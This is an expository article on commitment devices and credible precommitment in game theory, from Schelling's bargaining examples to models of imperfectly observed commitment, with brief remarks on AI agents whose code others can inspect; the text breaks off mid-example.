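# Commitment devices and credible precommitment in game theory, and what they mean for AI agents that others can inspect

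## What makes a commitment credible

In game theory, a player makes a commitment by removing or penalising some of its own later options. A commitment device is whatever makes the commitment binding: a contract, a machine, a delegate, a reputation or a computer program. The purpose is to change what another player does. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, and an enemy who knows this may decide that the ground is not worth fighting for.

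The modern study of commitment owes most to the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he argued that power over an adversary may rest on "the power to bind oneself". Schelling wrote about people, firms and governments. Software agents are now players too, and unlike with a human negotiator, others can sometimes look inside them. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) points out that one program can read another's source code much as one company can read another's bylaws. Whether this openness helps or harms the inspected agent depends on the game.

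### An empty threat

A game has players, actions available to each, and payoffs, which are numbers that rank the outcomes for each player (higher is better). A strategy is a plan for what a player would do at every point where it might have to move, including points that play never reaches.

*Subgame Perfection*, an online textbook chapter, opens with a mobile coffee van that may park near a university where another coffee business already trades. Suppose the established business is a chain, and that it announces a price war against any newcomer. With payoffs invented for illustration, the game looks like this:

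```
Van's owner
 ├── stays out ─────────────────  van 0,  chain 4
 └── enters ── Chain
                ├── shares ─────  van 2,  chain 2
                └── fights ─────  van −1, chain 1
```

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own alone. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the usual reason for using the concept. If everybody believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better by departing from it, so the belief could not last. The coffee game has two such equilibria, leaving aside plans that involve chance. In one, the van enters and the chain shares the trade. In the other, the chain plans to fight any entry and the van stays out. The chain has nothing to gain by changing its plan in the second equilibrium, because it never has to act on the plan while the van stays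 out.

A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which no player makes a threat or promise they would not carry out. To find it, one reasons backward from the end of the game tree. Once the van has arrived, the chain gets 2 by sharing or 1 by fighting, so it shares. The owner foresees this and enters, because entering yields 2 and staying out yields 0. Only the first equilibrium is subgame perfect, and announcing a price war does not deter the owner. A threat is credible when the other side believes it because the player would carry it out, so the chain's threat is not credible.

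The German economist Reinhard Selten introduced subgame perfection in 1965 and shared the 1994 Nobel Prize with John Nash and John Harsanyi (Econlib). Myerson traces the idea to Schelling's influence. In 1964, Selten had remarked that Schelling raised the question of how people bind themselves to threats and promises. Cooperative game theory at the time simply assumed that they could.

The chain can make its threat to fight credible by posting a bond. Before the owner decides, it deposits 2 with a third party and will forfeit the money if the van enters and the chain fails to fight. Sharing is now worth 2 − 2 = 0 to the chain and fighting is still worth 1, so the owner, who knows both figures, stays out. The chain collects 4 and gets its bond back. Schelling describes all such moves as a player visibly and irreversibly lowering some of its own payoffs. A bond of 0.5 would be too small, because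 sharing would still be worth 1.5, so the chain would share and the owner would enter. The bond is also risky, because if the owner never hears of it and enters anyway, the chain has to fight for a payoff of 1 instead of sharing for 2.

Selten's "chain-store paradox" casts doubt on whether the chain could instead rely on reputation, fighting the first newcomer to deter the rest. Suppose the chain faces newcomers in twenty towns, one after another. In the last town it has no one left to deter, so it shares the market. Fighting in the nineteenth town cannot change that, so the chain shares there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first town. The argument requires a last town that everyone can foresee. Where dealings have no fixed end, reputation can still serve as a commitment device, though *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that it requires accurate monitoring and patient players.

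### Two standard games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets a higher payoff by defecting, whether the other cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer the 3 they would each get from mutual cooperation to the 1 they get from mutual defection. The exact numbers are a convention. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect on a cooperator (5 here), R the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P the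 payoff from mutual defection (1) and S the payoff of the lone cooperator (0).

Better information does not help these players, because they already know everything about the game. An unconditional commitment to cooperate does not help either, because the other player can then get 3 by cooperating or 5 by defecting, so it defects and the committed player gets 0. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) observes that a *conditional* commitment does solve the dilemma. If one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. But conditional commitments are much harder to build, probably because the player must bind itself to a more complicated pattern of behaviour.

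In Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other. The payoffs can be the same four numbers with the lowest two swapped, so that the worst result now comes when neither driver gives way.

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Straight** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

In chicken, the best reply to "straight" is to swerve, and the best reply to "swerve" is to go straight, which gives two equilibria with opposite winners. In a third equilibrium, the drivers use mixed strategies, which choose among actions with set probabilities. Each driver goes straight two times in three, so they crash in four encounters out of nine, and each averages about 1.67. Now suppose one driver can throw the steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other. The other driver then gets 1 by swerving or 0 by going straight, and so swerves, which gives the first driver 5. Unlike in the prisoner's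 dilemma, an unconditional commitment benefits whoever makes it first. Game theorists call the player who commits the leader, and the player who sees the commitment and responds the follower. If both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, there is no follower, and both get 0.

### Threats, promises and warnings

"Commitment", "threat" and "warning" overlap in ordinary speech, but Schelling separates them by asking what a player would want to do when the time came. An unconditional commitment fixes a course of action, like driving straight. A threat fixes a reaction that the player would rather not carry out, such as the chain's price war. If the chain's payoff from fighting had been 3 instead of 1, the same announcement would have been a warning, because it would have truthfully described what the chain would do anyway, without any commitment device. In this sense, telling a trespasser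 "I will call the police" is normally a warning, and "I will shoot" is a threat.

A promise is a commitment made to the other party, who can hold the player to it or waive it. People need promises whenever an agreement leaves somebody a reason to cheat. Suppose the players in the prisoner's dilemma move in turn. If the first mover cooperated, the second would defect to get 5 instead of 3, so the first mover defects and both get 1. A penalty of more than 2 for that betrayal would make cooperation the second mover's better reply, and both would get 3. The second mover therefore gains from being punishable. Schelling makes the same point about corporations, whose legal "right" to be sued allows them to borrow money and sign contracts. Without a way to make a promise binding, even an agreement both sides want can fail. A kidnapper and victim may both want the victim released, but the victim may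 have no way to guarantee silence afterwards.

A threat often works only when it is paired with a promise. In one of Schelling's games, a player who gives in to a threat gets 0 and a player who defies it gets 1, so the player defies it. If the threatener also makes a binding promise of restraint, the player gets 4 for giving in, and the threat succeeds. The same holds for deterrence between states, because an enemy that expects to be destroyed either way has no reason to hold back.

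Schelling argued persuasively that a threat's credibility depends on whether the target believes the threatener must carry it out. A target that believes this compares its own payoffs and has no reason to care how much the threatener would suffer. Some game theorists of the 1950s, including Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, had instead thought a threat plausible only if it would hurt its target more than the threatener. The relative damage still matters to the threatener when the target might misunderstand or make a mistake. The threatener may then have to carry out the threat, and a player with more to lose from that will be slower to make one.

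### Irreversible, visible, understood in time

A commitment is less credible if its maker can cancel it. In Schelling's example, a house buyer makes a bet that he will forfeit if he pays above a set price, but the seller can look for the person holding the bet and pay for the buyer's release. Threats are also hard to make credible because carrying one out after it has failed to deter usually hurts both sides, so both would then like an excuse to drop it. The target knows this beforehand and will look for loopholes. Schelling therefore advises tying a threat to overt acts and clear limits, even somewhat arbitrary ones, and leaving as little as possible to later judgment. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* distinguishes "soft" devices, which attach a penalty to an option, from "hard" ones, which remove it. A hard device gives the target less reason to doubt the commitment, but its owner cannot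 back out if the commitment turns out to be a mistake.

The other side must also be able to see the commitment, and being told about it is a poor substitute. Schelling remarks that one can show somebody a loaded gun but cannot prove that one has it merely by saying so. Observation can also be partial, as when a firm gets only a rough report of what the market leader has done. Sometimes people gain by making proof impossible. A voter who could prove how they voted could sell the vote, and a thug could force them to vote a certain way. The compulsory secret ballot removes that proof, which leaves no market for votes and no point in threatening voters.

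Finally, the other side has to understand the commitment while it can still change course. When two bargainers deal by post and each can sign a final, binding offer, their letters may cross, which leaves them bound to incompatible terms and prevents a sale. A player known to be out of reach has a certain advantage, because no message can deter it from making its own commitment. Being out of reach also protects against threats. Schelling notes that a racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer who is never at home. But this defence must be in place before the threatener binds itself to act.

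In economics, "commitment device" can also mean a way for people to bind their own future selves, such as a savings account that charges for early withdrawals. Robert Strotz's work in the mid-1950s did much to establish this meaning, and *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self* (Fontaine, 2024) recounts that Schelling turned to it in the 1970s. This kind of device can work with nobody watching, but the strategic kind works only through what another player expects.

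### What another party can inspect

In a game of pure conflict, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player does not want the opponent to discover its strategy. Schelling thought nothing separated such games more sharply from those that mix conflict with common interest, where a player who has bound itself well *wants* the other side to find out. What there is to find out varies a good deal:

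- **A past action.** This may be a single irreversible step, like the burnt bridge, or a record of how the agent has treated others. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that a record is useful only if identities persist, since an AI agent with a bad history could otherwise return under a new name.
- **A contract or instructions.** These tell others what the agent owes, or what a principal has told its delegate to do. (A delegate is a person or program that acts for a principal under an objective or instructions the principal chose.) Schelling imagines trade negotiators whose instructions cover only cheese and cars, and who therefore cannot respond to a threat about any other tariff.
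- **An objective.** A manager's bonus formula is one example, and the goal that a developer sets for an AI system is another. Someone who knows it can predict the agent's behaviour in situations that no contract mentions.
- **Source code or weights.** Weights are the numbers that a neural network acquires in training and that determine how it behaves. In principle they are the fullest evidence of all, though having them is not the same as understanding them.

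An agent's transparency is how accurately others can read its objective, instructions or code before they act. Transparency is seldom complete. Duclaux and colleagues mention outsiders who can query a model but not see its weights, or who know only its model family. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) assumes that agents can see only how similar they are to each other.

Being able to read an agent's code does not bind the agent to it. *Conditional Recall* raises the problem that the owner may modify the code after the inspection, so the program that was read is no longer the one running. An agent can also be bound without being read. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a gate between an AI agent and the outside world that performs an action only if the agent supplies a correct proof that the action stays within a contract, which might set a spending limit of 2,000. The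 other party can then rely on the limit without knowing how the agent thinks. An agent that nobody can read or bind can only make promises, and *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) treats AI agents' promises as "cheap talk", because their operators can start and stop them at will and they may have no lasting reputation to lose.

Transparency may hurt an agent that others can inspect but that has no binding commitment. If the van's owner had been unsure of the chain's payoffs, he or she might have believed the chain's announcement of a price war and stayed away, leaving the chain with 4. An owner who can read those payoffs sees that the chain will share the market, so the van enters and the chain gets 2.

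## A house buyer who ties their own hands

Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea of gaining by binding oneself came in graduate school, from reviews of the first major book on game theory rather than from the book itself. Schelling then found examples during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations for the Marshall Plan. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) used the sale of a house to explain the argument.

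The house is worth $20,000 to its only interested buyer. Schelling gives no figure for the seller, so suppose the seller would refuse anything below $15,000. These are their reservation prices, the worst prices they would accept. The $5,000 between them is the surplus that a deal would divide. Both would prefer any price in that range to no sale, but nothing determines which one they should agree on. At any such price, at least one of them would have accepted a worse one, and the other knows it.

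The buyer wants the seller to believe that $16,000 is the most they will pay. Saying so achieves little if the seller knows the true figure, so Schelling's solution is to make the claim true. If the buyer wants the house because it is near their business, they could move the business, but then the house would be worth less to them and the lower price would be no gain. A better way is to make an irrevocable, enforceable bet with a third party, under which the buyer forfeits $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house, and to show the seller the contract.

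| Price | Buyer's gain without the bet | Buyer's gain with the bet |
|---|---|---|
| $16,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| $17,000 | $3,000 | −$2,000 |
| $19,000 | $1,000 | −$4,000 |

The buyer now does better by walking away than by paying more than $16,000. The seller can see this, and has to choose between $16,000 and no sale. Selling at that price leaves the seller $1,000 better off than keeping the house, so the seller accepts, and the buyer gets $4,000 of the $5,000 surplus. The bet costs the buyer nothing, because they never pay the forfeit.

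The forfeit must be at least $4,000 to make the $16,000 limit credible. With only $3,000 at stake, the buyer would still gain from any price below $17,000, so the seller could hold out for nearly that much. A buyer who set the limit below $15,000, with a forfeit large enough to enforce it, would lose the house. Schelling also allows for a seller angry enough to refuse the deal out of spite.

### Buying out the bet

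The seller's best reply is to find the other bettor, who collects $5,000 only if the house sells for more than $16,000, which will not happen while the bet stands. The seller can therefore offer the other bettor a modest sum to release the buyer, and warn that otherwise the house will sell for $16,000 and the bettor will get nothing. The warning is credible because the seller prefers $16,000 to no sale. If the other bettor agrees, the buyer's reservation price is $20,000 again.

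The holder may ask for more than a modest sum, because the release could be worth up to $4,000 to the seller. So the bet changes where the bargaining happens and who does it. Schelling's explanation is that the forfeit transfers money from one person to another rather than destroying it. If everyone concerned can negotiate together, they still have the same surplus to divide, and the outcome is as open as before.

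So a good third party is hard for the seller to reach or bargain with. If reaching the holder costs the seller $1,000 in travel, the buyer is committed to the extent of that $1,000. Bets with many people would be even harder to undo. Schelling also imagined firms that would specialise in holding such contracts. Their business would depend on a reputation for never renegotiating, so no single seller could offer one enough to release a buyer.

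An opponent can also attack a commitment by argument. If a union has vowed to accept no less than a raise in line with "productivity", management may try to show that the word has several meanings, so that the union's members cannot tell whether its leaders kept their promise. A negotiator who wants to give way may welcome this, because it lets them concede without obviously surrendering.

### Agents, audiences and other negotiations

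Few people can place an enforceable bet on their own behaviour, and Schelling found it remarkable that there is no simple, universal way to make commitments. Most of the devices in his essay come from ordinary institutions. A company's board can authorise an agent to pay at most $16,000 and then not meet again for several months. A seller who knows this also knows that the agent can't offer more. A principal can also hand the negotiation to someone with different incentives. An insurance company, for example, can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private motorist can, because it has a reputation to protect in later accidents.

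Public pledges work because backing down would hurt the people who made them. Before a wage negotiation, union officials who want $2 an hour and expect an offer of $1.60 may tell the members that the firm can easily pay $2, and that only incompetent negotiators would fail to get it. The officials then cannot accept less without losing control of the members or losing their jobs. Management faces a strike that the officials can no longer prevent, although they gave up that power themselves. A government can do something similar by stirring up public opinion before a conference.

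Such a pledge needs an audience that can see both the opening demand and the final terms. A party with no audience of its own may therefore push for secret talks, or obscure the final terms by replacing part of the wage with benefits that nobody can convert into an hourly rate. A pledge is also more credible if it rests on a round number or a principle rather than an arbitrary figure. It is hard to believe that somebody will hold out for $2.07½, but easier if that figure follows from a principle such as profit sharing.

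The audience can be the people a party negotiates with elsewhere. A union that bargains with many firms can say that if it makes a concession to one, it will have to make it to all, while a firm with a single plant and a single union has no comparable excuse. If the same two parties will negotiate again, each can stake its reputation with the other.

Joining two negotiations can also change who pays. In one of Schelling's examples, A and B each benefit from two projects. Each project costs 3, and is worth 2 to A and 4 to B. Only one party can carry out a given project, and neither can pay the other. A would never do a project alone, so B does both and gains 8 − 6 = 2, while A gains 4 at no cost. Now suppose B can commit to doing one project if A does the other, and neither if A refuses. A gains 4 − 3 = 1 by agreeing and 0 by refusing, so A agrees, and B's gain rises to 8 − 3 = 5. B needs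 the commitment because, if A refused, B would still rather do both projects than neither.

### Being out of reach

Schelling also considered a society in which anybody can make an offer final by saying "cross my heart". If each side knows the other's reservation price, the first person to make a firm offer wins. If the buyer first says "$16,000, cross my heart", the seller can only accept or refuse.

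Bargaining by post changes this, because a buyer's firm offer of $16,000 and a seller's firm price of $19,000 may cross in the mail and prevent a sale. Before signing a commitment, each side has to consider that the other may already have signed one.

In this situation a bargainer gains by being out of reach, if the other side knows it. Suppose the seller knows that the buyer is travelling and can send letters but not receive them. A firm offer from the seller cannot deter the buyer from signing, because the buyer will not read it in time. Only the seller's restraint can prevent a deadlock, so the seller has reason to hold back. A bargainer gains in the same way by not knowing what would count as a commitment by the other side. The advantage disappears if the buyer hides the isolation well enough, because the seller would then think that a firm offer could still get through. Schelling adds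 that a party that seems not to know it is cut off can frighten the other, because it may commit without realising the danger.

The same reasoning applies to threats. Schelling suggests, not quite seriously, that a law confining a kidnap victim's friends and relatives would make kidnapping unprofitable, because the kidnapper would have nobody to negotiate with.

### When both sides try

The house buyer wins because the seller has not made a similar bet. In a small model, both sides can try to bind themselves, and either attempt may fail, for example because a third party accepts a buyout or a board meets early.

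Two players divide 100. Before they talk, each can attempt to commit to taking everything, and each attempt holds with probability *q*, independently of the other. If neither has a commitment standing, they split evenly. If one has, its holder takes all 100. If both have, they get nothing. When both players attempt and *q* is 0.8, each faces these prospects:

| Which commitments hold | Probability | The player's share |
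|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.64 | 0 |
| Only the player's own | 0.16 | 100 |
| Only the other's | 0.16 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.04 | 50 |

If both players attempt, each gets 16 + 2 = 18 on average. The general formula is 100*q*(1 − *q*) + 50(1 − *q*)², which simplifies to 50(1 − *q*²). If only one player attempts, the player who refrains gets 50 if the attempt fails and nothing if it holds. That averages 50(1 − *q*), or 10. The player who attempts averages 50(1 + *q*), or 90. If both refrain, each gets 50.

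| | Attempt | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| **Attempt** | 18, 18 | 90, 10 |
| **Refrain** | 10, 90 | 50, 50 |

Attempting is better whatever the other player does, for any *q* between 0 and 1, so both attempt. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because at *q* = 0.8 each player averages 18 instead of the 50 each would get if neither attempted. If both devices improve to *q* = 0.9, each player averages only 9.5. But each player still gains by improving its own device. If one player's reliability rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and the other's stays at 0.8, the first player's average rises from 18 to 19 and the other's falls from 18 to 9.

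The example simplifies a model that Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen published in 2008. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* describes their article as showing that two sides may be unable to avoid aggressive, incompatible commitment attempts when they can make them only before negotiating and cannot be certain of success. Their earlier working paper, *Disagreement and Authority* (2007), showed that the problem remains even when success is certain, if commitments carry a small cost. Either one side gets the whole surplus, or both use mixed strategies and usually deadlock. With a cost of 1 and the payoffs above, each player in the mixed equilibrium attempts commitment 98% of the time. They deadlock in about 96% of encounters, and each has an expected payoff of 1 out of 100. Both know the size of the surplus, and each knows that the other is rational, so the failure does not come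 from a misunderstanding.

If commitments are free, a compromise in which both players commit to 50 can be stable. With *q* at 0.8, a player who demanded 100 from somebody who had tried to commit to 50 would average only 26. But even a tiny cost can undermine the compromise. Suppose a commitment costs 1. A player who expects the other to claim 50 will get 50 without committing, so they save the cost. The other player then faces somebody with no commitment, and does better by claiming everything.

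Vincent Crawford had reached a different conclusion in 1982, using a model that Dutta (2011) describes in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*. Two bargainers announce demands at the same moment. If the demands are incompatible, each privately learns their own penalty for backing down, then decides whether to stand firm or accept the other's offer. A commitment holds only if the penalty is high enough to deter its maker from abandoning it. Crawford found that agreement without conflict is usually possible when high penalties are likely, but that every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement when they are sufficiently unlikely.

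Dutta's own version shows why. The cost of backing down is either zero or prohibitive. Suppose both players start out demanding 50 out of 100, and then one raises its demand to 60. If each player has a 20% chance of facing the prohibitive cost, both get stuck only 4% of the time, and the greedier player averages 52.8. If the chance is 80%, both get stuck 64% of the time, and a player who demands more than 50 can't average more than 28. A reliable device therefore gives players a reason to moderate their demands in Crawford's model, while in the simpler game above it only raises the losses.

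Dutta particularly doubts the assumption in Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 model that a player whose commitment fails has to back down, even if the other player is backing down too and the first would gain by standing firm. Dutta also finds that no equilibrium contains disagreement when costs can range from zero to more than the whole pie, provided both players face the same cost and learn it almost exactly before deciding whether to concede. A greedier demand leaves the opponent less to accept, and so makes the opponent more likely to stand firm. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* applies the same idea to a longer negotiation, in which bargainers who know each other well agree immediately, and demands change gradually where there is delay.

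Whether two-sided commitment ends in conflict depends heavily on how commitments fail. *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information* (Miettinen, 2022) surveys this century's models and concludes that costly commitments with uncertain success can make waste unavoidable. Commitments may also decay. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), both sides begin with incompatible demands and wait until one side's commitment decays. The eventual terms are more equal when commitments decay faster.

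*Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* extends the analysis to groups in which members can vow to reject any proposal that gives them less than a set amount. A wasteful equilibrium always exists if agreement must be unanimous, but every equilibrium is efficient under any form of majority rule, probably because a majority can leave a stubborn member out.

### A reputation for stubbornness

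Many bargainers have no commitment device and just act as though they will never give way. The other side cannot be sure that they are pretending. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, model this doubt by assuming a small chance that each bargainer is obstinate by nature. An obstinate bargainer always demands the same share, accepts any offer at least that good and rejects the rest. Flexible bargainers can imitate this behaviour, which leads to a war of attrition in which each waits for the other to give in.

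Suppose each side demands 60 out of 100, so whoever concedes gets 40. Each loses about 5% of the value of a deal for every month of delay, so a flexible bargainer loses about 2 (5% of 40) by waiting another month. If the other side concedes first, the bargainer gets 60, which is 20 more than by conceding. Waiting and conceding are equally attractive when the other side concedes at a rate of 10% a month, because 10% of 20 is also 2. In equilibrium each side concedes at exactly this rate, because a flexible bargainer would always wait if the other side conceded faster and would concede at once if it conceded more slowly.

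Abreu and Gul's general formula for player *i*'s rate of concession is

λᵢ = rⱼ(1 − αᵢ) / (αᵢ + αⱼ − 1)

where αᵢ and αⱼ are the shares the two players demand and rⱼ is the other player's impatience. In the example it gives 0.05 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 0.1.

Every month without a concession makes it more likely that the other side is obstinate. If the chance is 1% at the start, it reaches 100% after about 46 months, by which time any flexible bargainer has conceded. Two flexible bargainers settle after about five months on average. Each expects a value of 40, which is what it would get by giving in on the first day, so delay destroys about a fifth of the value being divided.

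A more modest demand puts a player in a stronger position, because a player who makes one concedes at a faster rate, so holding out is better evidence of obstinacy. If one player lowers its demand to 55 and the other still wants 60, the greedier player gives in immediately with a probability of about 40%. The modest player's expected value rises from 40 to 46, and the other's rises to 45. If the chance of real obstinacy were one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the greedier player would give in immediately about 78% of the time. Abreu and Gul proved that delay disappears as obstinacy becomes rare. If both sides can also choose from a wide range of stubborn demands, their shares become inversely proportional to their impatience, so a bargainer who is twice as impatient as the other gets a third of the total.

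In this theory, being readable can hurt a player who is bluffing. Suppose one of the two players demanding 60 could see for certain that the other was flexible, but the other could not tell whether the first was. The exposed player could not build a reputation for being inflexible, so it would give in immediately and get 40, while its opponent got 60. The house buyer is in the opposite position, because a seller who reads the contract finds a real constraint.

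Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested this model in the laboratory by introducing obstinate types into the bargaining. The results fitted the theory qualitatively, as subjects imitated the obstinate types. Some subjects also made opening demands that gave way to the other side, so bargainers differ in more than their stubbornness.

### What people do with a commitment

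In the models, a player with a binding commitment uses it to take as much as possible. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested this by having two players divide 12 euros. A proposer offered a split, and a responder set the smallest offer they would accept. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one treatment, the responder could first make a binding, visible commitment to a minimum. A responder who cared only about money should have demanded 10 euros, leaving the proposer with 2.

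Responders instead committed to roughly half. When proposers could commit at the same time, both sides clustered still more tightly around an even split, although proposers had nothing to gain from committing. By the late rounds, almost no money went to waste in either treatment, while disagreements persisted in the game without commitments. These results are evidence against expecting deadlock whenever both sides can commit. But commitments in this experiment always held and cost nothing, so the results do not test the models in which attempts to commit are costly or likely to fail. Chlaß and Miettinen think the best explanations are reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity.

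A Copenhagen experiment tested a less obvious kind of commitment, the decision not to know something. In Poulsen and Roos (2009), *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, player A demanded a share of 100 points, and then player B made a demand. If the demands totalled 100 or less, each player received what they had asked for, and otherwise both got nothing. If B sees a demand of 99, B can do no better than ask for 1, so in theory A should ask for nearly everything. But if A can see that B has chosen not to look, a large demand no longer pushes B to ask for less. The players are then in effect moving at the same time, and an even split is the obvious choice for both.

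Poulsen and Roos recruited 254 people at the University of Copenhagen, who played for money over 15 rounds. Each person kept the same role throughout and met a randomly chosen partner in each round. There were four treatments:

- **Visible choice (72 people).** B decided beforehand whether to see A's demand, and A learned of that decision before making a demand.
- **Hidden choice (44 people).** B decided beforehand, but A did not find out what B had chosen.
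- **Late choice (64 people).** B decided only after A had made a demand.
- **No choice (74 people).** B always saw A's demand.

When A could see B's choice, fewer than 40% of B players avoided the information at first, but more than 85% did so by the end. When A could not see the choice, and so could not respond to it, B should in theory look. Most B players did so from the start, and B players avoided the information in only 18% of choices over all rounds. People thus needed more practice to see that ignorance could help them than to see that information could. A statistical analysis of individual choices suggested that they learned partly from their earnings.

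| Treatment and B's choice | A's average demand | A's average earnings | B's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, B does not look | 49.6 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| Visible, B looks | 63.3 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| Hidden, B does not look | 59.9 | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| Hidden, B looks | 59.9 | 46.6 | 33.7 |

B players chose whether to look, so the rows may compare somewhat different people and rounds. Still, visibly avoiding the information was associated with 15 more points for B and no loss for A. The gain came from fewer breakdowns. B players who saw a greedy demand often asked for more than the remainder, which left both players with zero. In the treatment where B always saw the demand, about 70% of B players who faced a demand of 80 asked for more than the 20 left over. When B had visibly not looked, A asked for exactly 50 in about 90% of cases, and B did so in 88%.

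When A could not see B's choice, not looking was a mistake. A players still asked for about 60 on average, B players who had not looked asked for about 49, and the two demands often added up to more than 100. These B players averaged 21.4 points, compared with 33.7 for those who looked.

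## A market leader whose move is seen imperfectly

The house buyer can show the seller a signed contract, but a firm that commits to a large output usually has no such clear proof, and its rivals may learn of the plan from trade gossip and incomplete figures. Most economic models of commitment nevertheless assumed that the follower sees the leader's move perfectly and at no cost. In the 1990s, economists began to ask how much of the leader's gain depends on that assumption.

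### Two firms and one price

Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 120 minus their total output. If they choose their outputs at the same moment, each makes 40 units in equilibrium, the price is 40, and each earns 1,600. If one firm made 50 units while the other still made 40, the price would fall to 30 and the first firm would earn 1,500. If it made 30 units, the price would rise to 50 and it would again earn 1,500.

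Now suppose one firm commits to its output first, and the other sees exactly what it chose. The follower's best reply is to produce half of what remains after subtracting the leader's output from 120, so it produces less when the leader produces more.

| Leader's output | Follower's best reply | Price | Leader earns | Follower earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 50 | 35 | 35 | 1,750 | 1,225 |
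| 60 | 30 | 30 | 1,800 | 900 |
| 70 | 25 | 25 | 1,750 | 625 |

The leader chooses 60 and earns 1,800. This is called the Stackelberg outcome, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described it in 1934. The leader needs a real commitment to reach this outcome, because once the follower has settled on 30, the leader would rather make 45 and earn 2,025.

The follower earns 700 less because it can see the leader's move. It would do better if the leader knew it could not see the move, just as the Copenhagen bargainers did better by visibly declining to look at a demand.

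### Why a slight error can be enough

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the follower's observation eliminates the leader's advantage. The result concerns pure-strategy equilibria, in which neither firm chooses at random. Suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's output that is right 99% of the time and otherwise names some other figure. An equilibrium in which the leader makes 60 then breaks down as follows:

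1. In equilibrium each firm correctly expects what the other will do, so the follower is certain that the leader makes 60.
2. If a report of 45 arrives, the follower attributes it to an error, because it knows that reports are sometimes wrong and is certain about the leader.
3. The follower therefore makes 30 whatever the report says.
4. The leader foresees this, makes 45 instead of 60, and earns 2,025 instead of 1,800.
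5. The follower's certainty was mistaken, so this was not an equilibrium.

The same reasoning rules out every output except 40, which is the leader's best choice against a follower that produces 40 and ignores all reports. Both firms earn 1,600, as if they had chosen their outputs at the same time.

With perfect observation, the argument fails at step 2. A follower that sees an output of 45 knows that the leader did not make 60, however sure it was beforehand that the leader would. The follower then makes 37.5, and the leader earns about 1,690, less than the 1,800 it would get by keeping to 60. If observation has an error rate of one in a hundred, or even one in a million, seeing 45 no longer proves that the leader did not make 60.

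The kind of error matters more than its frequency. Bagwell's proof assumes that any report can follow any action. If reports were never off by more than two units, a report of 45 would still rule out an output of 60, so the follower would respond to the report. Missing reports are also less damaging than false ones, which can destroy the leader's advantage even if they occur only one time in a hundred. *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) gives an example in which the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly with a known probability and otherwise sees nothing. The leader gets 7 by committing. If it abandons the commitment, it gets 6 when the follower sees this and 10 when the follower does not. The leader therefore gains by abandoning it only if the follower sees the choice less than three-quarters of the time, so its advantage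 survives even if the follower sees nothing one time in five.

Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, applied Bagwell's point to a chain store that faces newcomers in one town after another. David Kreps and Robert Wilson had shown in 1982 that such a chain can deter entry if newcomers think there is a small chance that it is committed to fighting. An uncommitted chain then fights early on to look committed. Adolph and Wolfstetter asked whether a chain that could commit itself would choose to do so if newcomers saw its plan with slight error. In the last town where the plan calls for a fight, the newcomer has learned nothing from the chain's past behavior, because an uncommitted chain would have acted the same way up to that point. The newcomer therefore still thinks a committed chain is unlikely, and enters. Fighting there would lose the chain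 money and deter nobody afterwards, so the chain would have left that fight out of its plan. The same argument rules out every plan that includes a fight, so newcomers enter every town unopposed.

### A leader who sometimes holds back

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding mixed strategies. If the leader is slightly unpredictable, the follower has a reason to read the report, and the leader has a reason to influence it.

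A game with two choices for each player shows how this works. The payoffs below, in German marks, are the ones Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller later used in an experiment. The leader commits by choosing the large output, and the follower gives way by responding with a small one.

| | Follower gives way | Follower stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader commits** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader holds back** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

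If the follower can't see the leader's move, the leader does better by holding back, no matter what the follower does. The follower therefore stands firm, and the leader gets 3.20. If the follower sees the move perfectly, the leader commits and gets 4.80.

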